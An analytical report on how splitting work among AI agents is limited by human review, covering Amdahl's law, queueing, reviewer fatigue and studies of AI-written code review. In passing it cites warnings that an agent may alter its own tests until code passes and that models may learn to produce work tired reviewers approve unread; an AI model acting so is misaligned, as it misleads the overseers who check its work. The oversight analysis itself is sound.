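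The Tower of Hanoi also suits this method unusually well, because the position of the disks contains everything a worker needs to know about earlier moves. *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long chains of reasoning, relies on this property in one of its baselines, which gives a model only the current position and asks for one move and the resulting position. Meyerson and colleagues assume that somebody has already divided the task into steps, and they treat finding a good division as a separate, open problem. They also acknowledge that a program can solve the puzzle. Their result is strong evidence that voting can make a very long chain reliable, but it doesn't test Wentworth's second premise, because no worker had to decide how to split the task.

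### Gains on parallel tasks, losses on sequential ones

Agents, which are models that use tools and act over many steps, can divide less regular work. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. Depending on the team, members worked separately, reported to a coordinator, talked to each other, or both reported to a coordinator and talked to each other. The study tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, and gave teams and single agents the same tools, prompts and total computation.

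Teams with a coordinator scored 80.8% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, which divides into parts that agents can work on at the same time. On web browsing, teams whose members talked to each other scored 9.2% higher. In a planning game where each action limits the next, every kind of team scored lower than a single agent, by 39% to 70%. These are relative changes, so a 70% drop would take a score of 50 to 15.

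Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where the single agent already succeeded more than 45% of the time. Coordination used up effort, and there was less room for improvement. Kim and colleagues estimate that agents working separately amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times when a coordinator checked the results before combining them.

Giving the teams and the single agent equal computation makes the comparison fair, but it left each team member with less computation than the single agent had. Kim and colleagues attribute some of the losses to this. Designers of oversight systems may be willing to pay for more computation, which could recover part of the difference. They may also face losses that the study could not detect, because it did not require teams to consist of weaker models or to keep their members ignorant of the overall task. The statistical model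 that Kim and colleagues fitted explains a little over a third of the variation in performance, but it correctly predicted the best arrangement for a new combination of model and task 87% of the time.

### When a handover is worth its cost

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) sets out a simplified mathematical model that can help explain why splitting a task produced a million moves without an error in one case and a 70% loss on planning in another. In the model, a single agent makes more mistakes as the material it has to keep in view grows, and a team loses something each time one agent hands work to another. Splitting does better on every sufficiently long task if the total loss that fresh agents would avoid is greater than the loss from a handover, but never does better, however long the task, if it is smaller.

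On this account, earlier theorists disagreed because they made different assumptions about how well a single agent handles long contexts. Some assumed that it uses everything in its context perfectly, so a team could never do better. Others assumed that its performance deteriorates as the context grows, which gives a team an advantage on long tasks.

The model fits the evidence fairly well. Handing over a Tower of Hanoi position takes almost no time, whereas in the relay experiment a handover could take up a player's whole ten minutes. The model also implies that splitting will be worthwhile on fewer tasks as single AI models get better at using long contexts. The case for splitting would then have to depend more on safety.

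Current models lose quality when they handle many things at once. In *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026), models that could solve a problem alone sometimes failed when other problems were in the same prompt. As the number of problems grew, the models did less reasoning on each one, without being told to. Only some tasks were affected. Grouping the others and running the fragile ones in smaller groups or alone used 43% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models process) than solving every task separately, with no loss of performance. Splitting work into the smallest possible jobs is therefore not always best.

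### Smaller questions for a small model

Splitting can also let a weak model learn something it otherwise would not. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026) trained tiny neural networks to multiply two pairs of numbers, add the products and give the last digit. With 160 training examples, a single network never learned a rule that worked on new cases. A pair of specialists, one for multiplication and one for addition, learned it in 40% or 100% of runs, depending on a training setting. If the inputs are single digits, a specialist has only 100 pairs to learn, while a single network has 10,000 combinations of four digits. The single network also learned the task when given enough examples, so splitting only reduced the number of examples needed. Some of the specialists' success came from memorised sums.

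*Decompose, Don't Expand* (Gowda, 2026) also found that a small language model did better with a narrower job. The test used a program that edits three-dimensional scenes from written instructions. A model had to work out which objects an instruction referred to, which operation to perform and which values to use. A model with 494 million parameters identified the right objects in 5% of cases when it did the whole job, and in 91% after Gowda split the job, without further training.

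Ordinary code had taken over that subtask. It looked up the objects by name and gave the small model the result, so eight of the nine models Gowda tested got the same score. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had scored only 68% without the code. Across all the subtasks, the small model rose from 27% to 85% and Fable from 89% to 90%. The split nearly closed the gap between a weak model and a strong one by removing work from both, not by dividing hard work among several weak models.

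Naming an unlabelled object from its description did not decompose and still required the model's own judgment. Scores ranged from 67% for the smallest model to 100% for the strongest, but with only nine test cases, that is a difference of three objects. The object-finding figures come from 22 cases. Code could find an object by name only because a person had already named it, and Gowda points out that the code depends on the same labels that weak models are bad at producing.

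## Why human review caps the speed of the whole system

Even when a task can be split without losing quality, the system can deliver finished work only as fast as people check it. Faster models shorten every step except human review, so review takes up a growing share of the total time.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made this argument about computers when many engineers hoped to gain speed by connecting large numbers of processors. Amdahl (1967) observed that about 40% of the instructions in ordinary production runs were for managing data, and that this work seemed to be sequential. A specialised machine might halve that share but was very unlikely to cut it by two-thirds. He concluded that this overhead alone would limit speed to five to seven times that of sequential processing, however many processors were used.

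His paper has no equations, but other people turned the argument into a formula, now called Amdahl's law. The serial fraction, *s*, is the share of the original working time that adding AI workers cannot shorten, which here means mainly human specification and review. Suppose AI does the rest of the work *N* times faster. A task that used to take one hour now takes *s* hours for the human part and (1 − *s*)/*N* hours for everything else, so

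speed-up = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*N*).

If *s* is 0.1 and *N* is 50, people still need six minutes and the AI needs just over one, which makes the whole task about 8.5 times faster. As *N* grows, the AI's time approaches zero and the speed-up approaches, but never exceeds, 1/*s*, or 10.

| Human share of the original time | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 50 times faster | Rest 1,000 times faster | Ceiling |
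|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 8.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 33.6 | 91.0 | 100 |

If people do 10% of the work, replacing models that are 50 times faster than people with models that are 1,000 times faster raises the overall speed-up only from 8.5 times to 9.9 times. Keeping the slower models and halving the human share would raise it to 14.5 times.

The same arithmetic applies when AI speeds up only one stage of a project. If writing the code for a chip takes a fifth of the schedule and becomes 20 times faster, the whole project becomes 1.23 times faster. In *Between Spark and Silicon*, Wang (2026) therefore proposes measuring hardware design by the time until a responsible reviewer can accept a change, rather than until the code arrives. Wang adds that an agent can produce more variants than engineers and their tools can examine, in which case the number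 of accepted changes may even fall.

Real teams of models speed up less than Amdahl's law allows, because the law leaves out coordination overhead. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) reports timings for teams of different sizes on tasks that the experimenters had already divided among the members. Speed-ups were significantly below Amdahl's limit even on highly parallel tasks, and there was almost no gain on highly sequential ones. In *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) adapt the law to teams of agents but describe the result as a back-of-envelope model, not a validated law.

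### Total hours and the critical path

Amdahl's formula treats human review as a single block of time. That is accurate if one person does all the reviewing, but when several reviewers share the work, the elapsed time can be much shorter than the total hours they spend.

In the tree of 781 nodes, checking every node at five minutes each takes one reviewer 65 hours. The critical path, the longest chain of steps that must wait for one another, takes only 25 minutes. A reviewer should not approve an answer before somebody has approved the subanswers it combines, but nodes on the same level do not depend on each other. Unlimited reviewers could therefore check all 625 bottom nodes in the first five minutes, the 125 above them in the next five, and so on up the tree's five levels, though the total human time would still be 65 hours.

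For numbers of reviewers in between, Brent's theorem gives an upper limit on the time. *GraphPerf-RT* (2025), a paper about scheduling parallel programs, states this limit as the total work divided by the number of workers, plus the critical path. If no reviewer sits idle while a node is ready, ten reviewers would need at most 3,905/10 + 25 minutes, or just under seven hours, and a hundred would need at most 64 minutes.

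These savings depend on whether reviewers can work on the checks in parallel. If each of the 781 checks could start only after the previous one finished, they would take 65 hours regardless of the number of reviewers. Extra reviewers would therefore save the least time on sequential planning tasks, where Kim and colleagues' teams also lost the most quality.

The tree's shape also determines how much rechecking a late correction causes. Correcting one bottom answer in a finished tree means reviewers must recheck that node and the four above it, which takes 25 minutes. If the top question changes, all 781 checks may no longer be valid. Wang calls this property "revalidation locality" and warns that the length of an edit is a poor guide to how much must be rechecked. A one-line change to a chip's design can upset timing across the chip, and a long rewrite can leave a proven interface intact.

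### What limits the number of reviewers

The 25-minute schedule needs 625 people for the first five minutes and only one for the last five. If all 625 stayed to the end, they would spend three quarters of their time idle on average. A company could keep them busy with nodes from other tasks, but each task would still use 65 hours of review. Finishing 100 such tasks a day would take more than 800 full-time reviewers.

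Most companies could not find 800 people with the right knowledge. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, note that the scarce resource is usually a small group, such as senior reviewers or the specialists who handle difficult cases, so a company's total headcount is a poor measure of how much it can review. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the price of such expertise will drive up the cost of verification, as will the long wait to learn whether some results were right. Checking some tasks could become too expensive even where it remains technically possible.

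Extra people also have to coordinate. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, models a team in which every person works with AI agents and everyone's output has to fit together. Faster agents produce more output to fit together, so each additional person adds more coordination work. With the numbers Liang chose, the team that finishes soonest has 100 people without AI and 18 with agents that make each person ten times as productive. The tenfold gain in productivity reduces the project's duration by only 45%.

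That result depends on the assumed overhead of integration, for which Liang has no measurements. Reviewers of separate nodes in a tree should have less to coordinate than engineers working on one product, because each reviewer sees only a question and its answer. But somebody still has to judge whether the combined answer makes sense, and adding reviewers at the bottom of the tree doesn't help that person.

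### Waiting for a reviewer

A piece of work may also have to wait before anyone looks at it. In the standard single-server model from queueing theory, work arrives at random, one reviewer handles it in order, and some reviews take much longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo use a more general version, in which

average wait = *ρ*/(1 − *ρ*) × (1 + *c*²)/2 × average review time.

*ρ* is the reviewer's utilisation, the share of available time that arriving work takes up, and *c*² measures how much review times vary. In the standard model *c*² is 1, so the middle term disappears. If the average review takes five minutes, the average wait is 20 minutes at 80% utilisation and 95 minutes at 95%. The busier reviewer receives 11.4 pieces of work an hour instead of 9.6, so 19% more work makes the wait almost five times as long. An organisation that wants fast approvals therefore has to pay for reviewers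 who are sometimes idle.

When work arrives faster than reviewers can handle it, the backlog grows without limit. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for handling large volumes of AI output, considers a cap on weekly review hours. The cap protects reviewers from overload but doesn't stop the backlog from growing. If reviewers can work 100 hours a week and 110 hours of work arrive each week, the backlog after a year is 520 hours, and a new submission waits more than five weeks.

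Reviewers who share a queue can greatly reduce the delay, as long as they have enough capacity. *SARC* (2026), a framework for governing AI agents, uses the multi-operator version of the model. With ten interchangeable reviewers and the same five-minute average, the wait falls to about one minute at 80% utilisation and eight minutes at 95%. But a specialist whom nobody can replace still has a separate queue. *SARC* also points out that an approval can come too late to be useful if the wait is longer than the time available to undo an action. The designer must then add operators, send them fewer cases, or block the action by default.

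AI assistance can lengthen a queue even when it reduces the average human time per task. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, it cuts that average from 60 minutes to 51, but 15% of the drafts contain errors that the reviewer misses and that later take a long time to repair. If one task arrives every two hours, the average wait rises from 33 minutes to 42, because other tasks have to wait while a long repair is finished. When more than about three tasks arrive every four hours, the saving in average time outweighs this effect and AI assistance shortens the wait.

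Reviewers may also respond to a long queue by checking less. Every minute spent on one draft delays all the others, so in Bartolucci and Vivo's model the best policy is to skip drafts whose risk of error is below a threshold that rises with congestion. When they made risky drafts more common in one calculation, the threshold rose from 11% to 33%, so the reviewer approved drafts with nearly a one-in-three chance of error without reading them. Nobody in the model is tired or careless, so better discipline would not solve the problem unless reviewers also had more time or less work.

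### The novelty bottleneck

Amdahl's law does not explain where the human share comes from or what happens to it as tasks get larger. Liang's main model, published in March 2026, tries to do both. It treats a task as a series of *E* small decisions. A fraction *ν* of them are novel, meaning that the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants. The model includes four kinds of human effort:

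- specification, which is telling the agent what to do in the novel decisions;
- verification, or checking the output;
- correction of the agent's errors;
- decomposition of the task into pieces that suit the agent.

Liang assumes that each kind takes a constant amount of effort per decision on average. Writing the last three constants as *cᵥ*, *c꜀* and *c_d*, total human effort is

*H* = (*ν* + *cᵥ* + *c꜀* + *c_d*) × *E*.

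Doubling the task therefore doubles the human effort. Liang admits that this is "essentially bookkeeping", since the proportionality follows from the assumptions. Liang considers it less obvious that a better agent never makes human effort grow at an intermediate rate, such as with the square root of the task. In the model, a better agent only reduces the four constants, and human effort keeps growing in proportion to the task until all four are exactly zero. Liang calls this the model's sharpest prediction and the one most likely to be wrong.

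The model rests on five assumptions, and Liang explains how each could fail.

| Assumption | How it could fail | Consequence, according to Liang |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions are roughly independent | One high-level instruction settles many of them | Much less specification, and perhaps slightly slower growth |
| Each decision is either novel or routine | The agent can partly guess, and is right 70% of the time, say | A less abrupt transition, but still proportional growth |
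| Verification means inspecting the output | Tests or formal proofs check it automatically | Verification effort could stop growing |
| People know in advance what they want | They find out during the work | People have to stay involved throughout |
| The agent does not learn during a task | It learns from each answer it gets | Specification could grow only with the logarithm of task size |

The fourth assumption would also fail if an agent pursued goals of its own, which Liang leaves outside the model.

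Liang thinks the model is most likely to fail if agents learn during a task. If the chance of needing a person were 1 at the first decision, 1/2 at the second, 1/3 at the third and so on, a thousand decisions would require about 7.5 human answers and a million would require about 14. If instead a constant 10% of decisions were novel and needed a person, a million would require 100,000. Liang says that no current system learns like this, because agents do not update their weights (the numbers they learned in training) while working. But an agent can get some of the same benefit by writing down a person's answers and reusing them for the rest of the task. The benefit depends on how often the same kind of question comes up again.

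The first assumption also looks weak for the systems in this report, because factored cognition depends on high-level instructions that settle many smaller questions. Liang replies that people discover some preferences only when they see a proposal. Someone who asks an agent to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year may still object if the app is legally doubtful or likely to collapse after six months. Liang plausibly expects larger projects to reveal more such preferences, but gives no evidence that their number grows in proportion to the work.

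Liang also simulated the model on tasks of up to 5,000 decisions, with 50 runs for each size and setting. The results are in units of the effort needed to specify one decision.

| Setting | Share of novel decisions | Human effort per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Low novelty | 10% | 0.377 |
| Medium novelty | 30% | 0.841 |
| High novelty | 80% | 1.990 |
| Medium novelty, more capable agent | 30% | 0.360 |

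Liang sets the effort of working without an agent at 1, so the agent roughly doubles human effort when novelty is high. A more capable agent that catches most of its own errors cuts human effort at medium novelty by more than half.

One can calculate these figures almost exactly from Liang's settings without running a simulation, so they are not evidence about real work. At low novelty, each decision takes 0.1 units of human effort to specify and 0.05 to verify. The agent leaves an error in 11.5% of decisions, and each error takes 2 units to correct, which adds 0.23 per decision and brings the total to 0.38. The simulation also leaves out decomposition. Liang describes the model as stylised and says the simulations do not prove it. The paper cites several studies of developers as consistent with its predictions, but none measures how human effort grows as tasks get larger, which is the quantity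 in dispute.

### How often a person has to check

Because errors compound over a long chain of steps, Liang calculates how far an agent can go before a person should check its work. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the chance of an error-free stretch must not fall below a target *R*, the person must check at least every

*k* = log *R* / log *p*

steps, rounded down. The table uses Liang's target of 80%.

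| Reliability of each step | Steps between checks | Checks in a 1,000-step task, including one at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4 | 250 |
| 99% | 22 | 46 |
| 99.9% | 223 | 5 |

The formula in Liang's paper does not support its conclusion that checking frequency "decreases only logarithmically with capability". When *p* is close to 1, log *p* is close to −(1 − *p*), so the interval between checks is about 0.22 divided by the error rate, 1 − *p*. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors therefore needs about a tenth as many checks. Liang also accepts an observation by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy that each additional "nine" of reliability, from 90% to 99% to 99.9%, takes roughly the same engineering effort. If that is right, the number of checks falls exponentially with effort, by a factor of about ten for each additional nine.

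A separate calculation in the paper, in which small errors gradually push the agent off course, leads to a similar conclusion. In this calculation, the interval between checks is inversely proportional to the square of the typical error, so halving the error cuts the number of checks to a quarter.

Liang is right that the number of checks grows in proportion to task length if reliability stays the same. A 10,000-step task at 99.9% reliability needs 45 checks instead of five. But whether people check more or less in future depends on whether task length grows faster than error rates fall, which the formula does not predict.

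Fewer checks do not always mean less reading. A reviewer who reads every step reads 1,000 steps whether they come in 250 batches or five. Greater reliability then mainly reduces interruptions and corrections, with about one error to fix instead of 50. It reduces reading only if the reviewer can judge the work at a checkpoint without retracing the agent's steps, which is easy for a position in the Tower of Hanoi and much harder for a half-finished economic policy. The reviewer must also be good at finding errors, because with a target of 80%, as many as one batch in five contains a mistake.

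### Tests, bigger projects and more reviewers

Some of the critics' replies to arguments from serial limits can only raise the ceiling, for example from 10 to 20 or 50. Others would remove it, so that output could keep growing without more human hours.

Automatic tests can replace some human review. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) found that developers who used software agents often relied on test results instead of checking the code. If verification makes up half of a 10% human share and tests replace all of it, the human share falls to 5% and the maximum speedup rises from 10x to 20x. People must still specify what they want, because a test can show that an answer is wrong without showing what the person wanted. In Liang's illustrative formula, full automatic checking reduces human effort at 30% novelty from 0.37 per decision to 0.08.

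Tests remove the limit only when people can state the whole goal at the start and a program can judge every result, as in Liang's example of searching for good training settings. People then do a fixed amount of work, however many candidates the system tries. For most other work, people have to keep adding tests and checking that the tests measure the right thing. Wang warns that an agent may alter its own test until the code passes, and that several agents checking each other may all misunderstand the task in the same way.

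Another reply is that organisations do more of whatever becomes cheap. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, reported that three programs at Sandia National Laboratories ran between 1,016 and 1,021 times faster on 1,024 processors. Their serial fractions were 0.4% to 0.8%, for which Amdahl's formula gives a speed-up of about 200 at most. The researchers had enlarged the problems to suit the machine. The parallel work grew with the problem, while the time for loading the program and other serial steps did not. If *s*′ is the serial share of the time on the faster system, Gustafson's law gives

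scaled speed-up = *N* + (1 − *N*) × *s*′.

With *N* = 50 and *s*′ = 0.1, this is 45.1, compared with 8.5 from Amdahl's law. The two laws are consistent but measure the serial share differently. A 10% share of the time on the faster system is only 0.22% of the time the same enlarged job would have taken before the speedup, and with that figure Amdahl's formula also gives 45.1. In *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law*, Shi (1996) argues that the laws are mathematically identical and that the dispute came from misunderstanding them.

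The speed-up from AI depends on whether human time grows with the work. A company might spend 10 hours of a 100-hour project on specification and review, and use AI to do 50 times as much of the other work in the same 90 hours. If the same 10 human hours are enough, the company finishes in 100 hours what would once have taken 4,510. If every extra piece needs as much human time as before, the human part grows to 500 hours, so work that would once have taken 5,000 hours takes 590, and the speed-up is 8.5 again. Under Gustafson's law, the limit therefore disappears for specification that people write once and reuse, but not for review of every output.

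Doing more work does not necessarily solve a proportionally larger problem, as *Speeding Up Parallel Processing* (1988) pointed out in response to the Sandia results. If the work grows with the cube of the problem's size, 1,000 times as much computation handles a problem only ten times as large. Likewise, a company that produces 50 times as much code should not expect 50 times as much value.

A company can also move people into review. Suppose ten people do a job in which review takes a tenth of their labour, and AI takes over the rest. If only one of them keeps reviewing, the company accepts no more work than before, however much the models produce. If all ten review, it accepts ten times as much, which is the limit set by Amdahl's law. Moving people therefore lets the company reach that limit but doesn't raise it. It also works only if the other nine are able to review, which is doubtful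 where the scarce people are senior specialists.

Amdahl's law assumes that every unit of output needs the same mix of work as before, but that mix may have reflected old prices, and a company may be able to change what it makes. A research team that used to run a few carefully planned experiments could run thousands of cheap ones and have a program discard most of them. If the cheap work is a good substitute, the human share per useful result falls, and the team can exceed the limit that the old mix implied. But if each advance still needs an expert's judgment, the limit remains. The theoretical dispute is about how far such substitution can go, which the formulas don't determine.

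These limits apply only to work that waits for human review. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that pressure to automate will lead companies to release unverified work rather than slow down for review, so a system with too few reviewers may lose oversight instead of speed.

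## What happens when people review AI output at scale

When there are too few reviewers, output can slow down, or reviewers can approve changes without looking closely enough to find faults. Software companies keep records of who approved each change and when, and those records contain evidence of both problems.

### Twice the output, three written reviews a month

He et al. analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company set its target in June 2025. By April 2026, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests each per month, 2.09 times the early 2025 figure of 21.2. The median pull request also grew, from 35 changed lines to 61, so the increase didn't come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

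AI tools account for only part of the rise. He et al. compared how each developer's output changed after they adopted AI with how output changed over the same months for coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use at the April 2026 level multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how heavily to use them, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

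The company's total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests | Before the target | End of the study |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by a person | 89% | 68% |
| With a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
| Merged | 91% | 85% |

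The total amount of careful human review did not fall. If these percentages apply to the full volume, the number of pull requests with a written human comment rose by about two thirds (3.1 × 21/39 ≈ 1.7), slightly faster than the number of reviewers, and the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The median reviewer wrote about three reviews with comments per month throughout, while approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

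Reviewers wrote about the same number of comments after their load doubled, which looks more like a limit on attention than a sudden improvement in the code. An approval without a comment still doesn't prove that the reviewer was careless, because the code may have needed no correction or an AI tool may already have pointed out the problems.

Review also slowed where people still did it properly. AI-labelled pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to completion than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. They received about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. Before output surged, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a written human comment took more than about 63 hours from first commit to completion. That threshold peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026.

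Delays across the whole company still fell in early 2026 because fewer changes went through the slow queue. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. Careful review was therefore slower than before, and a growing share of changes avoided it. A count of merged changes shows neither problem. Anthropic's self-reported eightfold rise in merged code per engineer has the same limitation, because it measures how much code was accepted, not how closely anyone read it.

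### Whether more faults got through

If thinner review had let many more faults through, developers should have undone more changes and written more fixes. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly. In the week after merging an AI-labelled pull request, its author was 5.3 percentage points more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository than after merging one without the label. But the author was also 4.8 points more likely to open a new feature there, so these authors seem to have been busier generally.

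Human review may never have prevented many such failures at this company, or the AI reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for. He and colleagues examined periods of at most two weeks, and some faults take longer to appear. Their comparison also misses any fault repaired by someone other than the original author. They had no data on incidents or on how hard the code will be to maintain, so they claim only that they found no sudden drop in quality. The company was also an unusually favourable place to use AI, with no cap on spending and many new repositories.

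Developers elsewhere do report faults that are hard to see in review. In the study by Newman and colleagues, 40% of respondents said they encountered subtly incorrect code more often than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said less often. One developer described an AI-written fix to a mail program that solved the original problem but would almost always have broken how people view their mail. The team noticed this only after merging the fix. Passing tests can make such a change look safe to a reviewer who doesn't know that part of the product well.

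### More code but few more releases

Merging a change is only one stage in producing finished software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) also measured later stages. They combined GitHub activity for more than 100,000 developers with records of their AI use, and compared developers who adopted a tool with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code as the developer types raised the number of commits (saved changes) by 40%. The cumulative increase was 140% with interactive agents and 180% with autonomous agents.

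MIT Sloan reports that releases rose by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues found that four large app marketplaces had a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

They attribute the gap to the work that people still have to do between writing code and shipping it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. In a standard economic model with this elasticity, equal weight on both kinds of effort and a fixed amount of human effort, 2.8 times as much AI effort raises output by only 24%, and unlimited AI effort raises it by 26%. The equal weights are arbitrary, but the example shows how a large increase in code can lead to a small increase in shipped software. Amdahl's law describes a similar limit for time.

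This is better evidence that human work as a whole slows output than that review does, because the estimate also covers deciding what to build, testing it with customers and preparing the release. Releases may also contain more changes than they used to, so counting them may understate the gain. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* doesn't contradict the doubling that He and colleagues found, since they had no release records and could not follow the extra changes past the merge.

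### Two tracks in public projects

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that in public GitHub projects, pull requests written by agents were less likely to receive any review than those written by people, although the gap narrowed over time. The agents' pull requests also had a shorter median time to merge in every month of the study.

That may not conflict with the 20% delay at the company, because the two comparisons differ. He and his colleagues compared similar changes by the same author and timed them from the first human review, so changes that no person reviewed didn't affect the result. The GitHub figures include those changes and don't adjust for what the agents were working on. Agents' pull requests can easily be quick on average if many go through unread.

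Reviewers who do engage with AI-written code seem to spend more effort on it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-written code than for human-written code. He and colleagues found longer reviews with more comments, but no increase in rounds. Both results are consistent with some AI-written changes getting slow, careful review while others go through quickly with little or no human attention.

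### What a heavy load does to reviewers

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues list five bottlenecks that make human supervision hard to scale. These are limited attention and throughput, biased judgement that shifts with context, disagreement about values, weak reasoning about what would have happened otherwise, and a lack of expertise to verify the work. Hiring more reviewers directly addresses only the first.

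Newman and colleagues studied the reviewing load by interviewing 24 developers, most of them chosen because they reviewed a great deal, and surveying 2,590 people at the same company in July and August 2026. Smaller groups of respondents provided the comparisons with the time before AI-assisted writing.

| Compared with before AI-assisted writing | Agreed or said more | Disagreed or said less |
|---|---|---|
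| Keeping up with reviews is harder | 56% | 22% |
| I feel pressure to review faster | 42% | 13% |
| My reviews are less thorough than I wanted | 47% | 19% |
| Review leaves me mentally drained | 56% | 24% |
| I have less patience and focus for review | 53% | 19% |

One developer said that colleagues in a rush "want an approval, they don't want a review". Such answers show that reviewers feel they are doing a worse job, but not how many faults they miss. Only 9% of the people Newman and colleagues emailed took part, and overloaded reviewers may have been more willing to answer. Respondents didn't report a clear increase in changes merged without a review they had wanted to give, so the decline they describe is mostly in review quality.

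Fatigue is one of several ways attention fails. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), also describes automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much. Reviewers with this bias stop maintaining their own understanding of the task, so they have nothing to check a wrong answer against. Reid and colleagues warn that an organisation may not notice the decline until long after it has begun, because every approval still appears in the records.

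*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers overseeing coding agents relied on test results and treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do. These shortcuts save time and usually work. They fail when an agent departs from its plan or when the tests don't cover the fault, which is when a human check is most useful.

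### Losing the skill to review

Over time, reviewers may also get worse at checking the work. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in 1983 as an irony of automation. A more capable system leaves its operator with less practice and less knowledge of the current situation, so the operator is least prepared in the rare cases where the system needs help. Mitchell and colleagues apply her argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer".

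The survey by Newman and colleagues partly supports this worry. Respondents agreed, by 62% to 19%, that their exchanges with authors now felt less like mentoring and, by 50% to 28%, that code review had become less useful for learning new ways to write code. If junior developers learned to judge code through review, a company could have fewer capable reviewers in a few years. But respondents were split, 43% to 38%, on whether review had become less valuable for understanding their own company's code, and nobody tested their skills.

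A sceptic could reply that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns pages for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks for permission in the middle of a sequence of actions that the person has to keep in mind. They add that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. This explains why adapting could be harder but doesn't establish that people will fail. Much of the evidence for lasting damage comes from people's own reports or from other tasks, such as essay writing.

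### Approving an agent's next step

Many agents pause to ask permission before an action such as deleting a file or running a program. Mitchell and colleagues describe approval fatigue, in which users who see these requests repeatedly stop paying attention to what they approve. They don't report how often users approve the requests.

A high approval rate is hard to interpret because careful and careless reviewers can both produce one. Suppose 98 of every 100 requests are harmless. A perfect reviewer approves those 98 and stops the two harmful ones, while someone who clicks "yes" without reading approves all 100. Their approval rates differ by only two percentage points, and the difference shrinks as agents improve and make fewer harmful requests.

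Mitchell and colleagues therefore suggest watching how reviewers behave as well as what they decide. A reviewer may be losing focus if reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or if complex actions take no longer to approve than simple ones. An organisation can also plant known errors and count how many the reviewer catches. Such monitoring has risks, because employers could use the data to judge staff, and reviewers who know they are being timed may simply wait before clicking.

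Careless approvals could also affect the next model. If developers treat an approval as a sign that the agent did well, training may favour confident summaries and simplified plans that tired people accept quickly. Mitchell and colleagues raise this feedback loop as a possibility but have not measured it. It would make the shortage of attention more serious than a backlog of unreviewed work, because reviewers hired later would face a model that had already learned to produce work people approve without reading.

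One remedy is to have the agent ask for approval less often. It can work within fixed limits without permission, then present all its changes together when the work is complete. The reviewer is interrupted less and can see how the changes fit together, but learns of a mistake only after the agent has built further work on it. The agent still needs approval before taking any action that can't be undone.

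### What organisations do about it

The company studied by He and colleagues responded mainly by moving review to AI tools. Newman and colleagues asked about a wider range of measures, apart from AI review. The table gives the share of respondents who had used each measure or seen it used, and the share who ranked it among the two most helpful.

| Measure | Used or seen | Among the two most helpful |
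|---|---|---|
| Authors check their own work before asking for review | 41% | 27% |
| Authors explain what the change is for | 36% | 26% |
| Changes must be ready, with a passing build, for example | 41% | 15% |
| More people or hours for review | 31% | 11% |
| A limit on the size or complexity of a change | 18% | 11% |

The most popular measures return work to the author. This matters because 49% of respondents said that authors were now more often unable to explain a change, while 26% said this happened less often. An author who has read the code can remove obvious faults before anyone else reviews it. Total human effort may not fall, but the reviewer no longer does all the work.

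Limits on the size of changes are less common, but about three in five people who have seen them ranked them among the two most helpful measures, compared with about one in three for extra people or hours. These are opinions, and Newman and colleagues did not test whether any measure reduced errors. At the company He and colleagues studied, changes grew larger as output rose, so we can't learn from it what effect keeping them small would have.

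Organisations can also reserve human review for risky work. Reid and colleagues recommend automatic rules for low-risk, reversible actions, and human review for actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to have a large effect. Newman and colleagues found that 36% of respondents were already judging risk more than before to decide how closely to read. Reviewers used to read less closely when an author had a good record, but AI has made that record a less reliable guide. One developer said that every change now needed the scrutiny due to an intern's code. Sorting by risk can also fail, because a harmful action wrongly marked as low-risk never reaches a person.

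The last option is to produce less. Reid and colleagues propose a maximum load for each reviewer, above which the organisation would add reviewers, slow the system down or pause its less important agents. An organisation that adopts this limit deliberately accepts slower output to keep review from becoming a formality. The company with the doubling target instead prioritised output. Its managers counted merged changes and had no comparable target for careful reviews.

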